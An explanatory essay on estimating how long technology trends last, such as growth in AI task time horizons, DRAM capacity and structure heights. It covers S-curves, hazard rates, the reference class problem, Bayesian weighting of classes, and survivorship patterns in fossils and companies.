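# How long will a technology trend last? Choosing the reference class

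## What a technology trend is, and what it means for one to end

Technology forecasting uses evidence to predict how a technology will develop. One widely used method, trend extrapolation, fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it into the future. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies of the method, notes that the method's success depends on choosing a suitable curve. A trend, in this sense, is a measured quantity that has changed at a roughly steady rate, usually a steady percentage per year. A forecaster's estimate of how long a trend will last depends a good deal on what they compare it with.

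Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is one example. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose someone asks in 2026, when the trend is seven years old, how likely it is to end within two years.

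Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers a forecast for people who treat AI as a complete mystery. It treats the trend like any process of unknown lifespan observed at a random moment. Such a process should last about as long again as it already has, so the trend should run for another seven years or so, with a 22% chance of ending within two. Data on other technologies suggest a lower chance. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a collection of eleven data series by the research group AI Impacts, contains 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus. That is 18 endings in about 460 years of progress, or roughly 4% a year, which gives about an 8% chance of an ending within two years. This calculation is crude because AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, and because it assumes that each plateau ended a period of progress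 and that old trends are no more likely to end than young ones. Still, the two forecasts differ by a factor of almost three, and no fact about AI accounts for the difference.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double, its doubling time, therefore stays constant. If y(0) is the starting value and d the doubling time, then

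y(t) = y(0) × 2^(t/d).

A time horizon that starts at one minute and doubles every seven months reaches 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, after ten doublings, which take 70 months. On an ordinary chart, this series looks flat in the early years and very steep in the last few months. Taking logarithms turns the formula into log₂ y(t) = log₂ y(0) + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling has the same height, whether it runs from one minute to two or from 512 to 1,024, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

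Nothing physical doubles forever. An S-curve, or sigmoid, describes growth that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, set out the equation behind the most common version, the logistic curve:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y.

Here y′ is the rate at which y grows, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and the equation reduces to y′ = ky, which is exponential growth. As y rises, the bracket shrinks. Absolute growth peaks when y reaches half of L, which is the logistic curve's inflection point.

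The three curves below all start at 1 and have the same initial growth rate, a doubling every year. Only their ceilings differ.

| Year | Exponential, no ceiling | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

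After five years, a ceiling of 1,000 has lowered the curve by about 3%, and a ceiling of 10,000 has lowered it by a third of one percent. Real measurements are rarely precise enough to detect differences that small. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) uses a logistic curve fitted to data on a growing population, with a starting density of 0.72%, a ceiling of 79.74% and measurement noise of about 2.3 percentage points. After three years, that curve is at 9.9%, and an exponential with the same start and growth rate is at 11.2%. The gap is smaller than the noise in a single measurement, but two years later it has grown to 32 points.

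We can learn a lot about the growth rate from early data but, as Sandberg and colleagues put it, very little about the ceiling or the inflection point. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to the growth of time horizons. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) nevertheless fits S-curves to AI progress and forecasts a plateau in the near future.

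### What counts as an ending

A trend can end without flattening against a ceiling. A forecaster who extends a steady rate will be wrong after any lasting change in that rate, whether it is a halt, a slowdown or an acceleration.

According to Astral Codex Ten, several generations of aircraft engine each improved until they reached their limits, and the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to build the next one. Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, also stalled. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, date the end of its exponential growth to 2004. The main reason, according to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), is that faster clocks need more power, and chips already used so much that going further made doubtful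 economic sense.

Growth in computer memory capacity slowed but did not stop. According to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, makers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years for two decades. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Annual growth fell from about 59% to 41% and then to 19%.

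Growth in AI time horizons may instead have sped up. METR (2026) re-estimated its trend in January with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both the old task set and the new one. For systems released since 2023, it was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new. The old set gave only weak evidence of a speed-up, because the margin of error, 129 to 211 days, included the long-run figure. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* reports a sharper contrast, with a doubling every seven months since 2019 and every four months since 2024.

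Whether these trends "ended" depends partly on the definition. If only a halt counts, the DRAM trend had not ended by 2010, and the trend in AI time horizons still has not. If any lasting change of rate counts, the DRAM trend ended in 1998 and its successor ended in 2006, while the original AI trend may have ended around 2023, when progress was getting faster. S-curves raise the same difficulty. At the inflection point of a logistic curve, yearly gains are at their largest, but the percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its initial value, so the line on a logarithmic chart has been bending for some time.

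Deciding whether a trend has ended also takes judgment. The cost of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat, at least until Muehlhauser and Rieber collected the data. In 2012 nobody could have known whether the trend had ended or had only been interrupted.

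The choice of measure matters just as much. In 2004, clock speed stopped growing exponentially, but the number of transistors per chip continued to do so because manufacturers began to put several processor cores on one chip. Computations per dollar, the measure most buyers care about, also kept growing exponentially in Muehlhauser and Rieber's figures. A historian compiling past cases could therefore record the industry in 2004 as either an ended trend or a continuing one, depending on the measure.

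This problem is worse for AI progress, because a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on a particular set of tasks. The required success rate matters little for the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that horizons at 80% reliability were roughly five times shorter than at 50% but grew in a similar way. The scale matters more. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human 2 to 30 minutes are of nearly equal difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially. But their result implies that a system whose underlying ability rose steadily would move quickly through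 the 2-to-30-minute range and then appear to slow down, even though it was still improving at the same pace.

Different tasks can give very different results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own work. For the same models at 80% reliability, he puts the METR-style horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His METR-style numbers are converted from another index of AI ability, and a few months is a short time to judge a growth rate, so this is thin evidence that the trend is ending, but better evidence that what counts as "the trend" depends on the tasks measured.

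A series can also stop because the test behind it can no longer measure further progress. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as rising fast and getting harder to measure. If this left a gap in the chart, a forecaster could not tell from the gap whether progress had ended.

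### Survival and hazard

Once the forecaster has fixed a measure and a definition of an ending, every past trend has a duration, T, and questions about lasting become questions about how durations vary. Two functions, both borrowed from the statistics of lifespans, do most of the work. The survival function is the probability that a trend lasts beyond a given age. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it ends now, given that it has survived so far. In symbols,

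S(t) = P(T > t) and h(t) = f(t)/S(t),

where f(t) is the share of all trends, counted from their start, that end per unit of time at age t.

If 60 of 100 past trends are still running after ten years, and six of those 60 end during the eleventh year, then S(10) is 0.6 and f is about 0.06 per year, so the hazard rate is 0.06/0.6, or 10% a year. A forecaster looking at a ten-year-old trend needs this 10%, rather than the 6% of the original hundred that ended that year, because the 40 trends that ended in the first ten years are no longer relevant. The same division works over longer spans. If 30 of the hundred last beyond fifteen years, a ten-year-old trend has a chance of S(15)/S(10) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%, of lasting at least five more years.

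The two forecasts of AI progress differ in their hazard rates. The AI Impacts collection gives a rate of about 4% a year, which we assume is the same at every age. Under Astral Codex Ten's rule, the rate is one divided by the trend's age in years, so it is 14% a year at age seven and 7% at fourteen.

The AI Impacts figure also shows how to treat trends that have not ended. The data include 23 periods of progress but only 18 plateaus, so at least five periods have no plateau after them. If those periods were still running when the data stopped, they are censored, meaning that the forecaster knows only their minimum duration. Dividing the number of endings by the total years of progress includes the years from these unfinished trends. Averaging only the finished trends would leave those years out, and because long-lived trends are the most likely to be unfinished, it would tend to make trends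 look shorter-lived than they are.

### Forecasting from a mechanism or from past cases

Neither forecast of the AI trend uses knowledge of how AI works. The alternative is to forecast from the mechanism, which is the process that produces the trend and whatever will eventually limit it. Epidemics are the standard example. In the simplest models, if each infected person infects R₀ others at the start, an outbreak begins to subside once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease. With an R₀ of 3, that is two thirds. A forecaster who knows R₀ doesn't need to know how long other epidemics lasted. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that the formula assumes a uniform population that mixes at random, and that estimates of R₀ for a new disease are most uncertain early on, when they would be most useful.

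Expert knowledge of a mechanism doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. In a 2005 book, the futurist Ray Kurzweil took his projection of clock speeds up to 2016 from the semiconductor industry's own 2002 roadmap. The industry probably understood the mechanism as well as anyone, but Muehlhauser and Rieber note that actual growth fell substantially short of the projection.

For AI, forecasters only partly understand the mechanism. They know how data centers work and what they cost. Astral Codex Ten reports that, on that basis, those who model the process in detail think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody can fully explain why larger models keep improving so regularly. Forecasters can use a mechanism to predict only as far ahead as they know its inputs.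 They need past cases for the years beyond that, or from the outset if the limiting factor is unknown.

Past cases also cover causes outside the mechanism. No model of magnetic recording would have included a flood in Thailand, but a broad enough collection of past trends will contain some that such accidents cut short. However, the forecaster then has to decide which trends belong in the collection.

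## The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes. John Venn, a nineteenth-century English logician, illustrated this with a man called John Smith, who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 of every 100 men aged 30 live another year, compared with 90 of every 100 residents of India and 20 of every 100 men with cancer. All three figures could be correct and all three apply to Smith, but each gives him a different chance of surviving the year. An insurer can't tell from the figures alone which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

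Using everything we know about Smith doesn't solve the problem, because a class that matches him in every respect contains only him, and we can't calculate a survival rate from one person. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes the same difficulty in court. A woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, which makes her background risk look low. The company's lawyers point out that she smokes and compare her with other smokers. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the jury has no statistical ground for preferring either.

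Venn thought the problem fairly mild when the classes are nested, like thirty-year-old men, humans and animals. We then prefer the narrowest class that has enough members, because it resembles the case most closely. Classes that only partly overlap are harder. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor can't tell from these figures what to advise an English patient with tuberculosis, because such patients might nearly all die in Madeira or nearly all recover. Technology trends also overlap this way. The growth in AI time horizons is both a computing trend and a trend that depends on rapidly rising investment, and a forecaster may have figures for each class but none for trends that belong to both.

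### Why a different theory of probability doesn't help

Frequentism defines a probability as how often something happens within a class, so the probability depends on which class we choose. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the other major interpretations of probability have versions of the same problem. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes in which an event occurs, and that share depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The propensity interpretation treats a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so we have to decide which features belong to the set-up. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, which depends on how we describe the evidence.

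Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the reference class problem if they allow any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek objects that such a theory doesn't make clear why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. If subjectivists add that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Arjun Devanesan, a philosopher at King's College London, makes this point in response to a proposal that doctors should read probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. He argues that doctors would still have to decide which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

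Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional. "The chance that this trend ends within ten years" is then incomplete, just as "Leeds is north" is. It needs a reference class, as in "the chance that a trend ends within ten years, given that it is a trend in bridge building". This removes the apparent contradiction between John Smith's three survival rates, because each is conditional on a different reference class. Hájek concedes that it doesn't tell us which rate to act on.

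### One trend in three classes

The record height of man-made structures illustrates what a forecaster gains and loses by narrowing the class. In the data that AI Impacts collected, the record rose from 1950 to 1963, stayed the same for 46 years and began to rise again in about 2009. A forecaster who wants to know how long the new rise will last could compare it with all eleven technologies in the collection, with the two that concern very large structures (bridge spans and structure heights), or with the earlier rise in structure heights alone.

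The table gives the hazard rate in each class, calculated as before. Bridge spans contribute 37 years of progress before a plateau that began in 1937, and another 38 years after it ended, with progress still continuing in 2020. The earlier rise in structure heights contributes 13 years. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which assume that the hazard rate is constant and that plateaus occur independently.

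| Reference class | Plateaus | Years of progress | Hazard rate per year | Range for the hazard rate | Chance of ending within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All eleven series | 18 | about 460 | 3.9% | 2.3% to 5.9% | 32% |
| Bridge spans and structure heights | 2 | 88 | 2.3% | 0.3% to 6.3% | 20% |
| Structure heights | 1 | 13 | 7.7% | 0.2% to 28% | 54% |

The narrower classes are more relevant. The full collection includes the fuel efficiency of tractors, the temperature at which materials superconduct, and the brightness of artificial light, which lasers increased by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years. These seem to have little to do with tall buildings. Bridges at least share some of their engineering problems, such as wind and the structure's own weight.

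But narrowing the class quickly leaves few cases. The uncertainty in an estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. With a single plateau, the range is wide enough to include both a trend that will probably end within a few years and one that could last for centuries. One judgment call can also change the result. AI Impacts started the height series in 1950 because the earlier data are sparse and show no clear trend. If the rise had started ten years earlier, the hazard rate in the narrowest class would be 4.3% instead of 7.7%, while the rate for the full collection would barely change.

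Even the range for the full collection is probably too narrow. Eight of the 18 plateaus began between 1933 and 1943, during the Depression and the Second World War, and AI Impacts notes that the war caused large changes in research priorities. If a few shared causes produced many of the plateaus, they are weaker evidence than 18 unrelated plateaus would be.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

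The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the best-known rule for this trade-off, which is to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". The mathematician James Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts the rule but says we should narrow a class only by features relevant to the outcome. Restricting the class to technologies whose names begin with B, for example, would not improve it.

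Franklin defines relevance as correlation. The number of bathrooms is relevant to the price of a house if houses with different numbers of bathrooms tend to sell for different prices. We can find out by measuring the correlation or by drawing on what we already know. In one American case that Franklin and Cheng both discuss, a court had to estimate how much heroin a Nigerian smuggler had carried on seven earlier trips through New York's Kennedy airport. It used the average amount carried by Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. The man also worked as a toll collector on a bridge, but nobody thought toll collectors were a better comparison.

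This works well when there are plenty of cases. A property valuer with hundreds of sales can measure which features matter and still have enough similar houses left. With only eleven technologies, we can't measure much, so we have to judge relevance mostly from background knowledge. Reichenbach's rule also doesn't specify how reliable the statistics must be. A forecaster who wants to know the hazard rate to within a factor of two has to use all eleven series, which give a 32% chance that the trend ends within ten years. A forecaster who will accept a much rougher figure can use just the two large-structure series, which give 20%.

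The rule also doesn't help when classes overlap. Reichenbach thought we should draw no conclusion until we have statistics for the overlap. Franklin agrees that nobody has solved this version of the problem. He adds that the problem matters little when the classes give similar estimates, and that any way of combining conflicting estimates is unreliable.

### Treating the choice as model selection

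Cheng's solution is to treat a reference class as a statistical model. A curve fitted to scattered data misses the real pattern if it is too simple. If it is too complicated, it also fits the random noise and so predicts new data badly. Cheng argues that an overly broad class leads to the first error and an overly narrow class to the second. Statisticians already have formulas for balancing the two errors, and he proposes using them to choose reference classes.

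One of these is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities that the model estimates from the data, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. A lower score is better, so each extra quantity has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. If a class has d endings in Y years of progress, and we assume a constant hazard rate, then its contribution to ln L is

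d ln(d/Y) − d.

We can use this to test whether large structures need a separate class. A model with a single hazard rate for all eleven series, with 18 endings in 460 years, scores 154.7. A model with two rates, one for large structures (2 endings in 88 years) and one for everything else (16 in 372), scores 155.8. The lower score is better, so this slightly favors the broad class. But there are too few data to show that large structures are different, and that doesn't establish that they are the same.

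The result is also fragile because, although the formula is objective, its answer depends on a judgment about one line on one chart. Someone other than AI Impacts might have read the 45 flat years for bridges as slow progress. Large structures would then have one ending in 133 years, and the scores would be 151.3 for the single rate and 148.5 for separate rates. With those scores, the formula would select the narrow class, which would have a hazard rate below 1% a year.

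Cheng doesn't claim to have solved the problem in general. He notes that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, and argues that courts don't need to, because each side proposes a class and the jury only has to decide which of the two is better. Forecasters don't have two opposing sides to narrow the options for them. Franklin also questions the preference for models with few parameters, which makes sense in physics, where simple laws are common, but is harder to defend in a field like economics. Some statisticians instead use methods that look for smooth curves and ignore the number of parameters. Different selection methods can also give conflicting results, a problem that *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection* examines using a debate in evolutionary biology.

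### Weighting several classes

Another option is to avoid choosing. The forecaster gives each class a weight, which is the probability that the new trend behaves like the members of that class, and then averages. If class i has weight wᵢ and gives the trend a probability pᵢ of ending in the next year, the combined forecast is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Bayes' rule then says how to change the weights as evidence comes in. If Lᵢ is the probability of the new evidence for a member of class i, then

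new wᵢ = wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …).

Suppose a new trend could belong to a short-lived class, in which 10% of surviving trends end each year, or to a long-lived class, in which 2% do. The forecaster has no idea which, and starts with equal weights. A short-lived trend has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of surviving for ten years, and a long-lived one has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance. If the trend does survive for ten years, the weight on the short-lived class falls to

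(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.82) = 0.30.

| Years survived | Weight on short-lived class | Weight on long-lived class | Chance of ending in the next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | 3.2% |

The forecast hazard rate falls as a trend ages, even though the rate is constant within each class. It falls because the forecaster learns more about which class the trend belongs to, not because the trend becomes safer.

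This seems the most sensible of the three remedies, because it makes the forecaster's uncertainty about the class explicit and lets evidence reduce it. But the evidence accumulates slowly, since each year of survival multiplies the odds in favor of the long-lived class by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. A forecaster who began 90% sure that the trend was short-lived would have to see it survive for about 26 years before thinking the two classes equally likely. After ten years, they would still put the chance of it ending in the next year at 8.3%, almost twice the figure for someone who began with equal weights. Most people who want a forecast can't wait long enough for the evidence to outweigh their starting assumptions.

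The method also needs a list of classes, and no complete list exists. It treats the classes as rival descriptions of the trend, only one of which is right. A trend that belongs to two overlapping classes may behave like neither, just as English tuberculosis patients in Madeira might fare worse or better than either statistic suggests.

### Reference class forecasting for projects

Even so, one field uses reference classes routinely. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to underestimate the costs, completion times and risks of their plans, partly because they pay too little attention to how similar plans turned out. Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later called this taking the inside view, or forecasting from the details of the case at hand. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of those details and forecasting from what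 happened in similar cases.

Their best-known example is a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of the time remaining ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar groups had taken. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Yet the expert had just given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

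Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned the idea into a procedure. According to Wikipedia's article *Reference class forecasting*, he developed it with the consultancy COWI, and the UK Department for Transport published it as official guidance in June 2004. The planner collects similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and uses it to adjust the estimate for the new project. If 80 out of 100 past tram lines overran their budgets by 40% or less, a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget would add 40% to the estimate.

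This works better for tram lines than for technology trends. Governments have built many roads, railways and bridges, and the final costs of most are known. A cost overrun also means much the same thing for each project, whereas forecasters disagree about whether a slowdown counts as the end of a trend. Finally, the method mainly corrects for planners' optimism, which skews nearly all project budgets in the same direction, so a planner can choose a somewhat wrong class and still get closer to the truth than the original budget. There is no reason to think that forecasts of technology trends share such an error, since some people underestimate how long trends will last and others overestimate it.

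A transport department that makes hundreds of forecasts can also see which reference classes gave accurate ones and adjust. Insurers do this routinely, for example by charging more for dangerous jobs once claims show that the difference in risk is large enough to justify separate prices. Someone forecasting a single technology trend gets only one result, possibly decades later.

### Does choosing a class just restate what the forecaster already believes?

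A skeptic could call the whole exercise circular, because people who expect a trend to end soon will compare it with trends that ended soon, and the resulting estimate will only reflect their opinion. In *by what metric do you judge a reference class*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer observes that everything has indefinitely many properties that could define a class, so people can almost always choose a convenient one. Cheng makes the same complaint about lawyers, who can get almost any background risk they want by changing the comparison.

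This is partly right. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), a reply to two legal scholars who had raised a similar objection, concedes that reference class problems are everywhere. But it argues that formal analysis can still be useful, because people can use a reference class without believing that there is only one correct class or that we can find it without judgment.

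I think the best reply is that people use judgment to choose the class, but the data then determine the number. For example, someone might compare the height record with large structures because they expect gravity and cost to stop such trends early. They would then find a hazard rate of 2.3%, which is lower than the 3.9% for technology in general. They could change their mind about large structures, or switch to a different class and explain why. Either way, other people can see what they did and argue with it, which is much harder to do with a hunch.

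The reply depends on the forecaster choosing the class before seeing the rates, and on the class having enough members to produce a surprise. Commenters in another LessWrong discussion, *contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, suggest checking rival classes against data, or using only the cases that fall into all of them. But checking requires many past cases, and combining classes leaves fewer. The skeptic is right about the height record when the forecaster insists on the narrowest class, which has only one plateau. The 54% chance of an ending within ten years then rests almost entirely on the forecaster's belief that other technologies are irrelevant to tall structures.

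## Three ways the risk of ending can change with age

The hazard rates for the height record were all based on the assumption that a trend is as likely to end in its fortieth year as in its fourth. A person's risk of dying changes with age, and a technology trend's risk of ending may too. A forecaster needs to know how the risk changes with age within a reference class, as well as how long its members last on average.

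Ecologists distinguish three types of survivorship curve, which plots the share of a group still alive at each age. The risk of death, or hazard rate, rises with age in Type I, stays constant in Type II and falls in Type III. Humans are the usual example of Type I. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, lists many insects, rodents, frogs and grasses under Type III, because they produce large numbers of young and do little to protect them. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems*, gives a formula for each type and identifies the plot on which its curve becomes a straight line.

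| | Type I (rising) | Type II (constant) | Type III (falling) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number surviving to age t | N₀ − ct | N₀e^(−λt) | bt^(−k) |
| Chance of ending in the next year | c/(N₀ − ct) | 1 − e^(−λ) | 1 − (t/(t + 1))^k |
| Straight line on | a plain plot | a semi-log plot | a log-log plot |

N₀ is the number at the start, c is the number that end each year, and λ is the constant hazard rate. The constants b and k set the height and steepness of the Type III curve, which is undefined at age zero and so starts a little later. A semi-log plot uses a logarithmic scale for the number of survivors only, and a log-log plot uses one for age as well.

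Suppose we follow 100 trends. If five end every year, all of them will have ended after 20 years, and the risk to each survivor grows from 5% in the first year to 10% in the eleventh and 50% in the nineteenth. If instead 5% of the remaining trends end each year, about 60 are left after ten years and 36 after twenty, and each survivor's risk stays at 5%. On a Type III curve with k = 1, out of 100 trends that reach age one, 50 reach age two, 10 reach age ten and 5 reach age twenty. The chance of ending in the next year falls from 50% at age one to 5% at age twenty.

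Real curves only approximate these formulas. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years. A survivorship curve for people therefore stays high for decades and then falls steeply. It is closest to a straight line on the plain plot, though it isn't straight on any of the three.

### Why a species need not age

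The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen expected groups of species to become more likely to die out as they got older, as organisms do. He looked for this pattern in the fossil record and didn't find it, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth, 2017). He published the result in 1973 as the law of constant extinction, which applies to groups living in similar ecological conditions. Under this law, a badly adapted species is still more likely to die out than a well-adapted one, but also knowing its age doesn't help predict whether it will.

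Van Valen's explanation was that every species competes with others that are also adapting, and new competitors replace the losers, so no species ever gets safely ahead. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, adds that a species consists of replaceable parts. An antelope wears out, but its offspring start afresh, and a slightly better adapted relative can found a new lineage without evolving all its traits from scratch. A species therefore doesn't wear out the way an animal does.

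To test the law, Žliobaitė plots the survivors of a fossil group against age in all three ways, fits a straight line to each plot and compares the values of R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. She applied this method to genera (groups of closely related species) of even-toed ungulates, which include antelopes, pigs and hippos. The semi-log plot was closest to a straight line, as the law predicts.

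She then ran the test on mammal species. Of the 19 orders with enough data, 16 fitted the constant-hazard curve best, although the fit for one was weak. The other three fitted the aging curve, but each had only 126 to 219 fossil occurrences, compared with more than 20,000 for rodents. Humans and their extinct relatives also seemed to age as species. Žliobaitė warns that this may only reflect researchers' enthusiasm for naming new human species, since a more conservative species list brings the pattern closer to that of other mammals.

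This is good evidence that a mammal species' risk of extinction doesn't rise with age the way an individual mammal's risk of death does. It is weaker evidence that the extinction risk is exactly constant, because the test picks the best of three curves and would probably miss a slight change with age. Žliobaitė notes that real data can follow a mixture of the three.

### When survivors look safer than they are

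Fossils of sea animals suggest a different pattern. Saulsbury, Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues write in *Age-dependent extinction and the neutral theory of biodiversity* that extinction risk often depends on age and is usually highest among young species. Johnson (2025) replies in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory* that nobody has established this as a general pattern, and that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible with it anyway. Young species, for example, tend to occupy small areas, which makes them easier to wipe out.

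A group's hazard rate can also fall with age when none of its members becomes safer. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a large database of marine fossils, in which older genera survive extinction events more often than younger ones. They built a model that gives each genus a random, fixed toughness at birth. At each extinction event in the record, the model multiplies each genus's toughness by a random factor representing luck, then removes the lowest-scoring genera, as many as actually died out. Fragile genera tend to die out early, so the old ones that remain are mostly tough.

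The model had one adjustable number, the importance of luck, and accounted for 64% of the variation in survival rates between genera of different ages across 84 events. Tikhonov and colleagues then let toughness grow or shrink steadily over a genus's lifetime. This hardly improved the fit, and the best-fitting rate of change was close to zero. Some individual genera may still have become hardier, since the test only measures a trend across all of them.

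The same effect lowered the forecast risk in the last section's example of short-lived and long-lived classes. It means the breadth of a reference class can change its type. In Ord's example, each radioactive isotope decays at a constant rate, but a mixture of isotopes decays ever more slowly as the less stable ones disappear. A broad collection of technology trends could likewise look Type III even if every kind of technology in it were Type II.

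### Constant extinction with a rise and a fall

Another pattern in the fossil record seems to contradict Van Valen's law. Many groups spread to more and more sites, reach a peak and then decline, so a plot of their range over time looks like a hat. If every group declines before it dies out, an old group should be closer to its end than a young one.

Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest looking at a group's peak instead of its extinction. They argue that competition decides when a group stops expanding, which can happen at any age, and that the group then shrinks until it is so rare that a change in the environment can wipe it out. They also show with simulations that a hat shape doesn't require a built-in lifespan. If a group's range changes at random but is somewhat more likely to grow when it has just grown, most histories have a single clear peak.

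To test their account, they used fossils of large mammals from North America, Europe and the Turkana Basin in East Africa. They measured competition by the average number of genera at each site, and environmental change by the height of the animals' teeth, which reflects how much local plants grew. The share of genera at their peak correlated more strongly with competition (0.48 in North America and 0.86 in Europe) than with the environment (0.10 and 0.14). Extinctions correlated more strongly with the environment (0.55 in North America and 0.63 in Europe) than with competition (0.11 and 0.47).

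The Turkana data don't show the same contrast. Peaks there had correlations of 0.87 with competition and 0.90 with the environment, but the series has only six time periods, so it is weak evidence either way. A bigger limitation is that the correlations concern the causes of a peak and don't directly show that a peak is equally likely at every age, which is what the proposed new name, the "Law of Constant Peaking", implies.

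The distinction between a peak and an extinction matters for technology too, because a trend can end long before anyone stops using the technology. A forecaster who used the dates when old technologies disappeared would be measuring the wrong event and could find a different type of curve.

### Companies

Researchers have proposed all three patterns for companies. New companies might fail more often because they lack experience and business relationships. Old companies might fail more often because they have accumulated rules and habits that no longer suit the market. A third argument is that start-up capital protects a company at first, and the risk of failure rises when the money runs out.

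In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues compared these ideas using 26,561 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. One of their methods, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, doesn't assume any particular type of curve. For each age, it calculates what share of the companies still under observation survive another year. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival function. If 95% of companies survive their first year and 90% of those survive their second, then S(2) is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. A company still trading in 2009 counts towards the shares up to its age in that year and then drops out, so the method uses censored cases.

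A curve with a constant hazard rate fitted the results well. The half-life, the time it takes half the companies to disappear, was about ten years regardless of industry. Leaving out the censored companies would have lowered the estimated half-life from 10.5 years to 7.0.

"Death" is a slightly misleading word here, because mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. Daepp and colleagues found roughly constant hazard rates both for mergers and for other causes, so the constant overall rate isn't just a result of combining them. But fewer companies disappeared in the first few years than a constant rate predicts. Companies also tend to join a stock market some time after their founding, so the data could miss a high risk soon after founding.

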